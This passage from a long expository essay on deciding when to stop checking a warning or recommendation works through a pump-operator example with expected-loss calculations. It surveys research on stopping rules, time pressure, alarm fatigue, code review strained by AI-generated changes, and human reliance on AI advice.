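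At the earlier price of 6 per reading, the same plan would cost 8.6, and she should reject the warning after the first contradicting result. Looking only one check ahead gives the right answer at 6 but the wrong one at 3. It fails at 3 because the first reading has no value on its own but makes the second one useful.

If she can take as many independent readings as she wants, each adding 3 to her loss, the best rule is to continue while the probability is between about 0.17 and 0.945. If she looked only one check ahead, she would continue only between 0.41 and 0.92. After a contradicting reading, the wider range lowers her expected total loss to about 8.5, compared with 9.5 for the two-reading plan. If the first reading is supporting, she still stops, because the probability is then 0.947, just above the upper limit.

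Looking only one test ahead can do more harm when each result is weak. In one of Busemeyer and Rapoport's experiments, participants played physicians deciding which of two equally likely diseases a patient had. Each test pointed to the correct disease 65% of the time. In the condition with a constant price, a test cost a quarter of a cent and a wrong diagnosis cost 25 cents. After the first test, a second can only strengthen the current diagnosis or produce a tie, so it has no value by itself. A person looking one test ahead would therefore stop after the first, be wrong 35% of the time and lose about 9 cents per patient. The optimal rule is to continue until the results for one disease outnumber those for the other by four. This takes about 11 tests on average, but it reduces errors to about 8% and the total loss, including the tests, to less than 5 cents per patient.

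### The price of a stricter rule

Moving the bounds further apart reduces errors but requires more checks. In Wald's test, the increase in checks can be small compared with the reduction in errors, because the bounds depend on the logarithm of the error rates. If the operator lowered the share of wrong warnings she would accept from 5% to 1%, the upper bound would rise from 2.89 to 4.50, and she would need three supporting readings in a row instead of two.

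*AeroBelief* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in a simulated aerial search. An aircraft searched a 25-by-25 grid of cells for a target, using a detector that could miss the target or report one where there was none. The looser rule ended the search at the first positive detection. The stricter rule required a current positive detection, a probability of at least 95% that the target was in the area in view, and two positive detections covering the most likely cell.

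In 4,320 tasks, the looser rule led to 1,314 false confirmations, or 30.42%. The stricter rule led to 29, or 0.67%, a 45-fold reduction, but it raised the average number of observations by 44%, from 17.77 to 25.61.

The looser rule did badly partly because it gave the detector many chances to raise a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, one of the simulation's settings, 18 looks at empty ground have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false alarm. An operator who watches a row of gauges and acts on the first abnormal reading has the same problem, even if each gauge is quite accurate.

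The stricter rule used about 26 extra observations for each false confirmation it prevented. That is worthwhile if a false confirmation is worse than making 26 extra observations, as it probably would be if a rescue team had to travel to the spot. With the stricter rule, the aircraft confirmed the true target in 84% of tasks, but about 15% ended without any confirmation. The comparison doesn't show whether the probability requirement or the second detection accounts for more of the difference, because the two were tested together. The aircraft also had exact figures for its detector's reliability, which an operator rarely has.

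### When the checks are not independent

Adding up the readings is correct only if the gauges' errors are independent. If two gauges share a sensor and both support the warning, the operator counts 1.50 twice and puts the probability at 0.988, when it should be 0.947. If both contradict it, she puts the probability at 0.059 instead of 0.333. She reaches a bound sooner than she should, and the error rates she chose no longer hold.

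Correlation also makes the two-reading plan useless. Suppose an independent gauge has contradicted the warning and the next two gauges share a sensor. If the first of these two supports the warning, the second will too, but the probability stays at 0.692. She will therefore reject the warning whatever the two gauges show.

Li, Li and colleagues tested what happens when a detector fails for a while instead of making isolated errors. In 128 tasks with no target, they forced the first eight observations to be positive. The search falsely confirmed a target in 57 of the tasks, although it required a probability of 95% and two positive detections. When they added a negative-control probe, an observation that should come back negative if the detector is working, the false confirmations fell to zero. The pump operator could do something similar by connecting the suspect sensor to a pump she knows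 is sound.

In 1,728 ordinary tasks with a target, the probe lowered the number of correct confirmations from 1,230 to 1,131 and increased the number of observations. Whether to use a probe depends on how often the detector fails in this way, which the experiment was not designed to estimate.

For many checks, nobody has measured the likelihood ratios. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, faced this problem when they tried to verify medical diagnoses by an AI agent. They had an LLM rate how well each step of the agent's work followed clinical guidelines, and added up the ratings as log-odds. They then used cases with known diagnoses to convert the total into a probability. If the probability was still too uncertain, their program consulted more guidelines and compared the diagnosis with the main alternatives.

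The ratings were useful evidence only when the LLM had a guideline to compare the steps with. Without one, the totals for correct and incorrect diagnoses did not differ significantly. Fitting the totals to known outcomes can also correct some double counting, because it shows how often a diagnosis with a given total turned out to be right. This fitting can't reveal a mistake that the agent and the LLM both make in a particular case.

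### How people stop when checks have a price

Busemeyer and Rapoport used the imaginary diagnosis task to compare several accounts of how people decide when to stop. Nine students took part in the first two experiments, and each diagnosed more than a thousand patients over 15 sessions. With so few participants, the results are better evidence of the range of plausible rules than of how common each one is.

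Earlier studies had shown that people accept weaker evidence as the number of tests grows. If every test costs the same and there is no limit on testing, the required lead should stay the same, because money already spent doesn't change what another test can reveal. If each test costs more than the last, it makes sense to accept a smaller lead as testing continues. In a 1969 study by Pitz, Reinhold and Geller, people often stopped after a long run of tests with no lead, even when they had physical counters to track the results, so they hadn't just lost count.

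Busemeyer and Rapoport found that participants neither followed the optimal rule nor behaved as though they were looking only one test ahead. They often continued until one result had a lead of more than four, when a person looking one test ahead would have stopped after the first test. A simpler rule fitted best, in which a person buys another test as long as the expected loss from deciding now is greater than the price of that test. Busemeyer and Rapoport also had to assume that waiting became more unpleasant with each test, and even then the predictions had systematic errors.

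At the pump, this simpler rule works well after a contradicting reading. The operator's expected loss is 13.3 and each reading costs 3, so she correctly continues. After a supporting reading, her expected loss is 5.3 and she again continues, although the second reading is worth only 0.42. The rule has her compare the cost of a check with her whole expected loss, when she should compare it with the part of that loss the check could prevent. This keeps her from stopping too early but leads her to take readings that are worth less than they cost.

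### Cognitive stopping rules

Outside experiments with set prices, people seldom have probabilities to work with. In a 1995 working paper, Nickles, Curley and Benson described four rules that people use to decide when to stop gathering information, and Browne and colleagues later added a fifth. Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe (2007) studied all five by asking 115 students to search online for a television, a job and a map of an obscure battlefield. *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality* (Gerhart and Windsor, 2017) repeated the study with 124 students. In both studies, the students explained in writing why and how they had stopped, and trained readers assigned each explanation to a rule.

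| Rule | When the person stops | At the pump | Share of searches, 2007 | Share of searches, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental list | She has covered every item on a list she made beforehand | She has looked at the gauge, the oil level and the sensor log | 40.6% | 36.6% |
| Magnitude threshold | She has gathered an amount of information that she considers enough | She has taken three readings | 22.9% | 27.7% |
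| Single criterion | She has found out about the one thing that matters to her | She has measured the bearing temperature | 10.1% | 15.6% |
| Representational stability | Her overall picture of the situation has stopped changing | She keeps arriving at the same account of the fault | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| Difference threshold | New information no longer adds anything | The latest reading repeats the one before | 2.6% | 6.5% |

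The remaining explanations fitted none of the five rules. Students used different rules for different tasks. In 2017, about half used a mental list for the television and the job, where they knew what they were looking for, while 57% used a magnitude threshold for the map. An operator with a written procedure for pump warnings is probably more like a student choosing a television, and one facing an unfamiliar fault is probably more like a student looking for the map.

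These shares are rough. The three readers in the 2017 study initially agreed only moderately well and settled some cases after seeing one another's answers. The students also gave their reasons after the fact, and they may not have known why they stopped.

A magnitude threshold resembles Wald's test if "enough" refers to the strength of the evidence. If it refers to the number of readings, the threshold doesn't depend on what they show. Two readings count as two whether they agree or conflict, although the operator should stop if they agree and probably continue if they conflict. A mental list has the same weakness, but someone can write the list in advance and include only independent checks. A single criterion is the best rule at the pump when a reading costs 6, because the operator should then take one reading and decide, whatever it shows.

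Under both the difference threshold and representational stability rules, a person stops when new information no longer changes anything. Several gauges reading from the same sensor would satisfy both rules without adding any evidence.

*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) describes searches in which the gain from each new piece of information drops for a while and then rises to its highest point. A person who stops at the first drop will miss the most useful information. Stopping when gains become small is sensible if they fall steadily, but the person has to know which kind of search she is doing.

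### Resolved doubt and the feeling of it

In Wald's test, the operator stops when a total that anyone with the same readings could calculate reaches a bound. People more often stop when they feel sure enough. Hausmann and Läge (2008), in *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making*, propose that each person has a "desired level of confidence" and keeps searching for information until she reaches it. This level works like one of Wald's bounds as long as her confidence follows the strength of the evidence.

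In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) observed 22 people deciding when they had checked enough. The participants read an article about the film industry and checked its claims against a dataset of 1,724 films. They could use an automatic checker called Auto Check, question an AI chatbot, search the data in a table or build their own charts. The researchers had planted six of the claims, of which three were true, two were misleading and one was impossible to settle from the data.

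Ten of the 22 participants stopped once they had visual evidence, usually a chart they had made themselves. Ten stopped when several tools agreed, and six participants were in both groups. One participant reported being mostly sure when the two AI tools agreed and completely sure when a chart agreed as well.

The two AI tools ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. Making a chart was a better check on them because the participant worked directly with the data. But a chart can confirm a number without showing that a claim follows from it. Most of the mistakes concerned the article's claim that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, which it based on dramas having the highest average rating. A chart of average ratings would confirm that dramas rated highest, but it wouldn't test the claim about what audiences prefer.

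Participants' average confidence in their verdicts was 6.35 out of 7. They judged the true claims correctly in 42 of 45 verdicts but the misleading ones in only 15 of 29. Most of the wrong verdicts on misleading claims were that the claim was true, and participants' average confidence when they called any claim true was 6.6. Thinh and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong verdicts, so some participants may have had doubts about the ones they got wrong. Still, participants' overall confidence was high even though they judged the misleading claims about as accurately as if they had guessed between "true" and "misleading".

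Their results also show that some reassuring checks provide little evidence. Auto Check called true claims true in 44 of 45 cases, but it failed to recognise misleading claims in 17 of 29 cases, usually calling them true. A "true" verdict was therefore only about 1.7 times as likely for a true claim as for a misleading one. It would add about 0.5 to a running total, a third of what a supporting gauge reading adds. One participant described being 90% confident after seeing a chart and using Auto Check for the remaining 10%. Even if the chart and Auto Check were independent, Auto Check's agreement would justify raising that confidence only to about 94%. These figures come from repeated verdicts on five claims, so they apply to this experiment, not to automatic checkers in general.

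Auto Check also never flagged the one claim that the data couldn't settle, calling it either true or misleading each time. Participants recognised the problem in three of their five verdicts. Running more checks of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Wald's test assumes that the observations can distinguish between the hypotheses. If they can't, a person who keeps checking until she feels sure will either continue for a long time or mistake a chance result for an answer.

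Confidence and accuracy can also rise together without new evidence. In two experiments with 54 people each, Quan and Chin gave some participants an AI assistant that summarised the notes they had made while comparing two options, without adding any information. Those participants were more confident and more accurate than the others, especially when information arrived in an unpredictable order. The summaries may have helped because people had forgotten or misjudged some of the evidence they had gathered. A similar review would help the pump operator less, because the operator has only two or three readings to remember.

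Before she stops, the operator can check whether the evidence justifies feeling settled by asking which results would change her decision and how likely they are. After one supporting reading, a contradicting reading would change it, but that has a 14% chance and would save her little. After one contradicting reading, two supporting readings in a row would change it by a wide margin, and they have a 30% chance. She may feel equally settled in both cases, but at 3 per reading she should stop only in the first.

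## Stopping when delay costs too much or priority falls

A gauge reading requires the same effort whenever the operator takes it, but the harm from the delay it causes depends on how fast the pump is getting worse and what else is waiting for her. She may therefore have good reason to stop checking while she is still in doubt.

### What a minute costs

Suppose reading the gauge takes 5 minutes and 1 unit of effort. If each minute of delay loses 1 unit, effort and delay total 6 units, as in the earlier calculations. The check is worth 12.8 units, and subtracting the effort leaves 11.8, or 2.36 for each minute of delay. If a minute of delay loses more than that, she should shut the pump down without reading the gauge.

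This limit applies if each minute of delay adds the same loss whether the warning is right or wrong, as it would if a crew stood idle until she decided. But delay may do harm only when the pump is faulty. If she leaves a faulty pump running, the loss of 40 already includes that harm. Delay then adds to her losses only when the warning is right and she obeys it after checking, which happens in 72% of cases. Checking is then worthwhile as long as each minute adds less than 3.28 to her losses in those cases.

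She may also be able to stop the pump before reading the gauge, so that a faulty pump can't get worse while she checks, and restart it if the gauge contradicts the warning. She would restart it in 24% of cases, and if each brief stop cost 20 in lost production, her average loss would be 13, including the effort. Accepting the warning without a check loses 20, so stopping briefly to check is better than that however fast a faulty pump deteriorates. If deterioration costs only 1 per minute, leaving the pump running while she checks is slightly better, with an average loss of 11.8.

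### Steady costs, deadlines and accelerating damage

In *Time-Critical Action*, Horvitz and Seiver (1997) draw on their work on trauma care and Space Shuttle propulsion failures to describe several ways the cost of delay can grow. In an urgent situation, it rises with every moment. With a deadline, delay does little or no harm until a certain moment and a great deal after it. Often the decision-maker doesn't know when the deadline will come and can only give a probability for each possible time.

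A faulty pump might run safely for 8 minutes and then seize. One gauge reading would take the operator only 1 unit of effort, but a second reading would finish after 10 minutes, too late to save the pump.

Suppose instead that a faulty pump is equally likely to seize at any time in the next 20 minutes. A faulty pump then has a 25% chance of seizing during the reading, which adds 7.2 to the average loss. This brings the total average loss from checking to 8.2, and the check is still worthwhile. If a faulty pump could last at most 10 minutes, the delay would add 14.4, and she should shut it down at once. Waiting also gives her evidence. With the 20-minute limit, half of all faulty pumps would seize in the first 10 minutes, so if the pump is still running after that, the probability of a fault has fallen from 80% to 67%. That is below her threshold of 71%, and she should leave the pump running.

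Damage can also accelerate, as when a worn bearing heats up and the heat wears it faster. Suppose each reading takes 5 minutes and the total cost of delay is 0.2 times the square of the number of minutes. The delay costs 5 for the first reading, 15 for the second and 25 for the third. Adding 1 for the effort of each reading brings these to 6, 16 and 26. If the first two readings conflict, a third is worth 18.8. An operator should take it if every reading costs 6, but with accelerating damage she should decide without it because it would cost 26.

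Designers could give the operator more time to check by issuing the warning earlier. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, a study of alerts for drivers, points out that an early alert is more likely to prove false because the threat may disappear. An earlier warning can still be worthwhile. Suppose an early pump warning is right only 60% of the time but leaves enough time that checking adds no loss beyond the 1 unit of effort. The operator loses 11.4 units per warning, or 19 for every real fault. With a later warning that is right 80% of the time but leaves no time to check, she loses 20 per warning, or 25 for every real fault.

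### Horvitz and Rutledge's time-dependent utility

In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (1991) describe Protos, an experimental program that recommended treatments in simplified medical emergencies. They gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, that could fall as treatment was delayed.

To measure the utility of treatment at a given time, Horvitz and Rutledge asked a decision-maker to imagine a different treatment that would either cure him instantly or kill him painlessly. They looked for the chance of death at which he would be indifferent between this gamble and ordinary treatment at that time. The extra chance of death he would accept to avoid waiting another minute is the cost of that minute. They expressed these costs in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death.

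Utility could fall by a fixed amount each second, u(t) = u(0) − ct, or by a fixed proportion, u(t) = u(0)e^(−kt). In the second form, utility falls fastest at the start and then more slowly, which is the opposite of accelerating damage.

Protos used the evidence it already had about the patient to calculate upper and lower limits on the probability of a disease, and the limits moved closer together as it worked. Before each further step, it estimated how much the extra precision would improve the treatment decision and compared that with the harm the delay would cause. It stopped when the expected improvement no longer exceeded the harm, or when both limits were on the same side of the decision threshold, so more calculation couldn't change its recommendation.

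In one case, a patient had very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause was either heart failure or a low volume of blood, and the treatment for each would endanger a patient with the other. After 115 seconds, Protos recommended treating heart failure. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the blood pressure in the case, which raised the decay rate k from 0.001 to 0.008, and Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds.

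If time is measured in seconds, a delay of 115 seconds loses about 11% of the value of correctly treating heart failure at the lower rate and 60% at the higher rate. Protos stopped in the less urgent case because its calculation had settled the choice. In the more urgent case, it stopped before settling the choice because further calculation would have done more harm than good.

Greater urgency didn't always make Protos stop sooner. Horvitz and Rutledge found cases in which it deliberated longer when utility fell faster, because the decision threshold moved with the limits and stayed between them. Small changes in the assumed rate of loss could also change the recommended treatment, which is a reason for caution because that rate is usually a rough guess.

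The threshold moves at the pump too. Suppose a faulty pump suffers 1 unit of damage per minute until the operator shuts it down.

| Minutes since the warning | Loss from obeying a right warning now | Probability needed to justify a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.714 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.741 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.800 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.909 |
| 40 | 40 | 1 |

An operator who puts the probability of a fault at 0.80 should shut the pump down immediately. If she is still undecided after 15 minutes and has learned nothing new, shutting it down is no better than leaving it running, and after that it is worse. A late shutdown prevents less damage to a faulty pump but loses just as much production if the pump is sound.

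Horvitz and Seiver measure the loss from waiting with the expected cost of delayed action, the difference between the best expected result available now and the best available later on the same evidence. For the pump, this measure is 4 after 5 minutes and 12 after 15 minutes. It then stays at 12 because she can leave the pump running, for an expected loss of 32 instead of the 20 available without delay. But she might still shut the pump down after half an hour, for an expected loss of 44. Horvitz and Seiver therefore add a second measure that accounts for the chance that people will choose badly after the delay.

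### Why evidence bounds may shrink

Fixed evidence bounds suit an operator who can take as many readings as she likes at a constant price. When time is limited, she should accept weaker evidence as the deadline approaches. The table applies to independent gauges and a price of 3 per reading.

| Readings she still has time for | Probabilities at which she should take another |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.17 to 0.945 |
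| Two | 0.22 to 0.94 |
| One | 0.41 to 0.92 |
| None | None; she accepts above 0.714 and rejects below it |

One contradicting reading lowers the probability to 0.333. She should then continue if she has time for two more readings. If she has time for only one, she should stop and leave the pump running, because she couldn't follow up a supporting reading with another.

The bounds also move closer together as the loss from taking another reading grows. One further reading is worthwhile at probabilities between 0.46 and 0.88 if the loss is 6, but only between 0.64 and 0.76 if it is 16. If the loss is above 20, a further reading is never worthwhile. When damage accelerates, an operator can pass through all three situations within 15 minutes.

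### What to do when time runs out

An operator who runs out of time should choose the action with the lower expected loss, given what she knows by then. She should shut the pump down if she hasn't read a gauge yet, but leave it running if a reading has contradicted the recommendation. Running out of time or energy doesn't make a recommendation more likely to be right, although Zerhoudi's simulated readers accepted any result they were too tired to check.

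Many systems have a default that takes effect if nobody decides. Horvitz and Seiver call the way a system runs while a decision is pending its "default state of control", and argue that a complete account of the cost of delay has to specify it. If the operator is still checking a recommendation to shut down the pump when time runs out, the pump stops if the shutdown goes ahead unless she vetoes it, but keeps running if the shutdown needs her approval.

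The designers should choose the default based on the warnings still undecided when time runs out. These may be less reliable than the rest, because operators deal quickly with the obvious faults. Suppose 80% of all warnings are right but only 60% of the undecided ones are. For each undecided warning, an automatic shutdown would lose 40 on average, while leaving the pump running would lose 24. A designer who used the 80% figure would wrongly choose shutdown as the default.

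### When the decision matters less

A check can stop being worthwhile because less depends on the decision. If both pump losses shrink in the same proportion, the value of the check shrinks with them, and a check costing 6 is no longer worthwhile once they fall below 47% of their original size. For example, if a standby pump takes over much of the work, a needless shutdown might cost 45 and ignoring a correct warning might cost 18. The check would then be worth only 5.76, which is less than it costs.

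She should still act on the warning without checking it, because at a probability of 0.80, shutting the pump down loses 9 on average and leaving it running loses 14.4. If only one of the losses shrank, her threshold would also move, and she might have to change her decision as well as stop checking.

A check may also not be worth doing because other work is a better use of her time, even if the pump matters as much as before. Reading the gauge takes 5 minutes and brings her a net benefit of 11.8, or 2.36 per minute, before subtracting any loss from delay. Suppose another check takes 2 minutes and 1 unit of effort and is worth 8. Its net benefit is 7, or 3.5 per minute, so if she has a steady supply of such checks, she should do those first and decide about the pump without the gauge.

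Work that can't proceed without her adds to the delay cost. Suppose each minute of delay at the pump costs 1, and three other warnings are waiting, each adding 0.5 per minute. The 5-minute reading then costs 13.5 in total, more than it is worth. With only two warnings waiting, it would cost 11, and she should still take it.

When she is going to do all the checks anyway, she should divide the loss per minute of waiting by the minutes each check takes, and start with the highest result. That isn't always the one losing most per minute. Suppose a pump loses 1 per minute and takes 5 minutes to check, while a valve loses 0.8 per minute and takes 2 minutes to check. The valve loses 4 while it waits if she checks the pump first, but the pump loses only 2 if she checks the valve first.

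### Queues and deferred checks

If warnings arrive every 4 minutes and each takes 5 minutes to check, an operator who tries to check them all will fall steadily behind. After an eight-hour shift, 24 of the 120 warnings will still be waiting, and the last will wait about two hours. To keep up, she needs to leave at least a fifth of the warnings unchecked, and it is better to choose which ones than to miss whichever are last in the queue.

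Code review has a similar problem, because AI tools now let programmers propose changes faster than their colleagues can read them. Programmers check one another's proposed changes, called pull requests, before merging them into a shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company's chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

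The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level then, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| What happened to pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

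The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. The lack of a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the check, but it seems unlikely that reviewers read twice as many changes as carefully as before.

At the worst point in 2025, one in ten merged changes took more than about 66 hours from first work to merge. That threshold later fell. For changes that received a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by sending work around the slow queue, not by reviewing each change faster.

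This would be a sensible response if reviewers had skipped the changes least worth checking, but the data don't show whether they did. Changes labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review as comparable changes by the same author. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of its changes than before, which suggests that quality did not fall suddenly. He and colleagues acknowledge that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. With fewer people reading the code, some faults could also take longer to find.

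*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational company and 2,590 survey responses, although not everyone answered every question. In the survey, 41% said they felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. 47% said that since AI-assisted programming arrived they more often fell short of the review they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often.

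Reviewers had also lost a quick way to set priorities. One developer used to read changes less rigorously when the author had a record of writing working code. Now the developer couldn't tell how closely authors had looked at the AI's code, so every change seemed to need as much scrutiny as an intern's work. Using AI for review didn't clearly help reviewers keep up. Developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty doing so, perhaps because those with the longest queues had the most reason to try it.

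A busy reviewer can put a check off instead of dropping it. When the pump operator does this, she is in effect rejecting the warning until she comes back. Suppose a faulty pump suffers 1 unit of damage per minute, and she puts the 5-minute check off for another 5 minutes. Her expected loss is 15.4 if she returns and 32 if she forgets, compared with 20 if she shuts the pump down without checking. She should defer the check only if the chance that she will return is above 72%.

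That chance can be hard to judge. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 15% of respondents said that, at least half the time, colleagues merged a pull request they had wanted to review before they could. Interviewees usually noticed this only in hindsight. Missing a review this way wasn't clearly more common than before AI-assisted programming, so it may be an ordinary feature of queues. An operator who defers a check can limit the danger by setting a time to return to it and deciding in advance what happens if she doesn't.

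### Alarms and workload

Operators also have to divide their attention among alarms, often with much less time for each one. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-Making and Response Strategies in Interaction with Alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants. Most participants ignored a significant number of alarms when they couldn't check them against other data and no more than half of the alarms were right. Giving people a way to check greatly reduced this. The benefit depended on the workload from the rest of the task, but not on how much effort a check took. An operator may therefore be willing to walk to a distant gauge on a quiet day but respond differently when she has several other jobs to do.

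Intensive care staff face far more false alarms than this. The systematic review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that as many as 85% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant. It cites earlier research which found that responding to alarms took 35% of a nurse's working time, and that excessive alarms could lead nurses to respond late or not at all.

A nurse may be right to respond to an alarm even when nearly all alarms are false. If missing a genuine alarm is 50 times as bad as responding needlessly, a response is worthwhile whenever the alarm has more than about a 2% chance of being genuine. But this calculation leaves out the other patients. When two alarms sound together, responding to a false one first can delay help for someone in danger.

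*Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms*, a study at a Kenyan hospital, describes earlier American research in which nurses reordered their work according to how urgent an alarm seemed for that patient. They were also more likely to respond to long or rare alarms. Favoring rare alarms is reasonable if a device that sounds constantly is usually wrong, but a nurse who does so may miss the one occasion when that device is right. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* describes a similar danger in nuclear control rooms, where frequent false alarms can make operators overlook critical ones, and the effort of judging whether each signal is valid adds to their stress.

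### Experiments with time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people follow wrong advice more often when they have to hurry. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. A simulated AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants followed.

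In the first experiment, 159 people worked alternately with and without a timer. When they saw the advice before answering, over-reliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, not a significant difference (p = 0.13). People who had worked with the timer kept working faster after it was removed, which made the comparison difficult. If the same thing happens at work, a rushed morning could affect how carefully people check during a quiet afternoon.

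In a second experiment, each of the 316 people stayed in the same timing condition throughout. The timer suggested 60 seconds per alien but didn't force anyone to stop.

| When participants saw the AI's advice | Over-reliance without and with a timer | Seconds per answer without and with a timer | Accuracy score without and with a timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 41% and 59% | 76 and 41 | 77% and 74% |
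| After a first answer of their own | 36% and 44% | 79 and 55 | 79% and 76% |
| Never | – | 86 and 44 | 66% and 51% |

For people who saw the advice first, the rise in over-reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but their accuracy hardly fell and they worked almost twice as fast, so relying more on the advice may have been worthwhile. At these average speeds, a person under time pressure who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in the 20-minute session and earn about 21.7 points. Someone who had to answer first would treat about 22 and earn about 16.6. The faster person would also lose about 2.4 more points through mistakes. The slower method would be better if losing a point did more than about twice as much harm as earning one did good.

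In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) found that people can hurry more than a deadline requires. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and to reconsider each judgment after seeing AI advice. In one condition, workers could earn a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. These workers took about 20 seconds on average, compared with about 30 when there was no limit, and their accuracy fell. They seem to have stopped early because they felt rushed.

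Haduong and Smith suggest that the time limit made people rely on the AI too heavily, but their regression analysis supports a smaller claim. The type of pressure significantly predicted accuracy, but not how well people used correct advice or resisted wrong advice. The task also offered little opportunity to check the advice, and extra time doesn't help much if the available evidence can't settle the question. People do barely better than chance at spotting deceptive reviews, and the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. When workers stood to lose money for each wrong answer, they spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

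In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair was of the same person. Participants then saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. They changed their minds in 17.7% of trials after seeing the faces for 2 seconds and in 14.8% after 10 seconds.

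The system's help raised accuracy most when people had seen the faces for the shortest time. Relying on it more in those cases may have been sensible, because people's own first judgments were worse and differed more often from those of an accurate system. Overall, though, people relied on it too little. Their final accuracy was only 78% to 80%, while accepting all of the system's answers would have given 92.3%. Even people who said they were "definitely" sure of their first answer were right only 73.9% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to the system's, the system would have been right in about 81% of the cases where they disagreed with it.

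Hua and colleagues also expected time pressure to make people accept more of the system's mistakes. When the system was wrong, people were less accurate after seeing its answer than in their first answers. Accuracy fell by 44% with 2 seconds of viewing time, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds. This is roughly the expected pattern, but the differences between viewing times weren't significant (p = 0.29). The system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

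This experiment limited how long people saw the faces, not how long they had to consider the recommendation. The photographs were gone by the time the system's answer appeared, so nobody could look again. The results show how people use advice when they have had little time to form their own view, but not how a deadline affects the checks they make after receiving the advice.

### Collision warnings and sepsis alerts

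Aviation authorities treat some warnings as too urgent to check. When two aircraft are on course to pass dangerously close, a collision-avoidance system can tell a pilot to climb or descend. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* requires pilots to follow such an advisory immediately, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in *Introduction to TCAS II* (2011), expects pilots to begin responding to a first advisory within five seconds.

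A pilot who looked for the other aircraft before following a collision-avoidance instruction could use up much of the time left to avoid it, and might see the wrong one. The two aircraft's systems also coordinate, so that one pilot gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who follows his own judgment instead can undo the protection for both. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although its system had advised a climb. The other crew was descending, as its system had advised. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

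Verification is still necessary under this rule, but most of it has to happen before the flight. Engineers and regulators can test the system over many simulated encounters and compare the harm from unnecessary manoeuvres with the harm from late ones. By following the rule, the pilot uses those results when there is no time to repeat the work.

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, usually leaves time for a doctor to examine the patient, but delay can be dangerous. *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes After Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) evaluated an alert system in five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed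 within three hours than among the others, after adjustment for differences such as illness severity.

This is consistent with prompt checks saving lives, but it doesn't prove that speed caused the benefit. Clinicians weren't assigned at random to confirm some alerts quickly and others slowly. They may have confirmed an alert sooner when the symptoms were typical and the right treatment was obvious, and those patients might have done better anyway. A crowded ward could also have delayed both the confirmation and the rest of a patient's care. Adjustment can account only for differences the hospitals recorded.

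The comparison group included both patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed late and patients whose alerts they never confirmed, so part of the difference could come from whether a clinician recognised sepsis at all. The main analysis also left out patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so it can't show how much harm or wasted work would result from rushing to confirm every alert. A trial that randomly varied how prominently or how soon the system alerted clinicians, and followed every flagged patient, would give much better evidence about the value of speed.

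## Placing checks in tasks that an AI agent carries out in many steps

The pump operator judges one recommendation at a time. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions on its own, such as opening files, running code or filling in web forms. It may take dozens of actions before it reports back. If an early action is wrong and nobody notices, the later ones build on the mistake.

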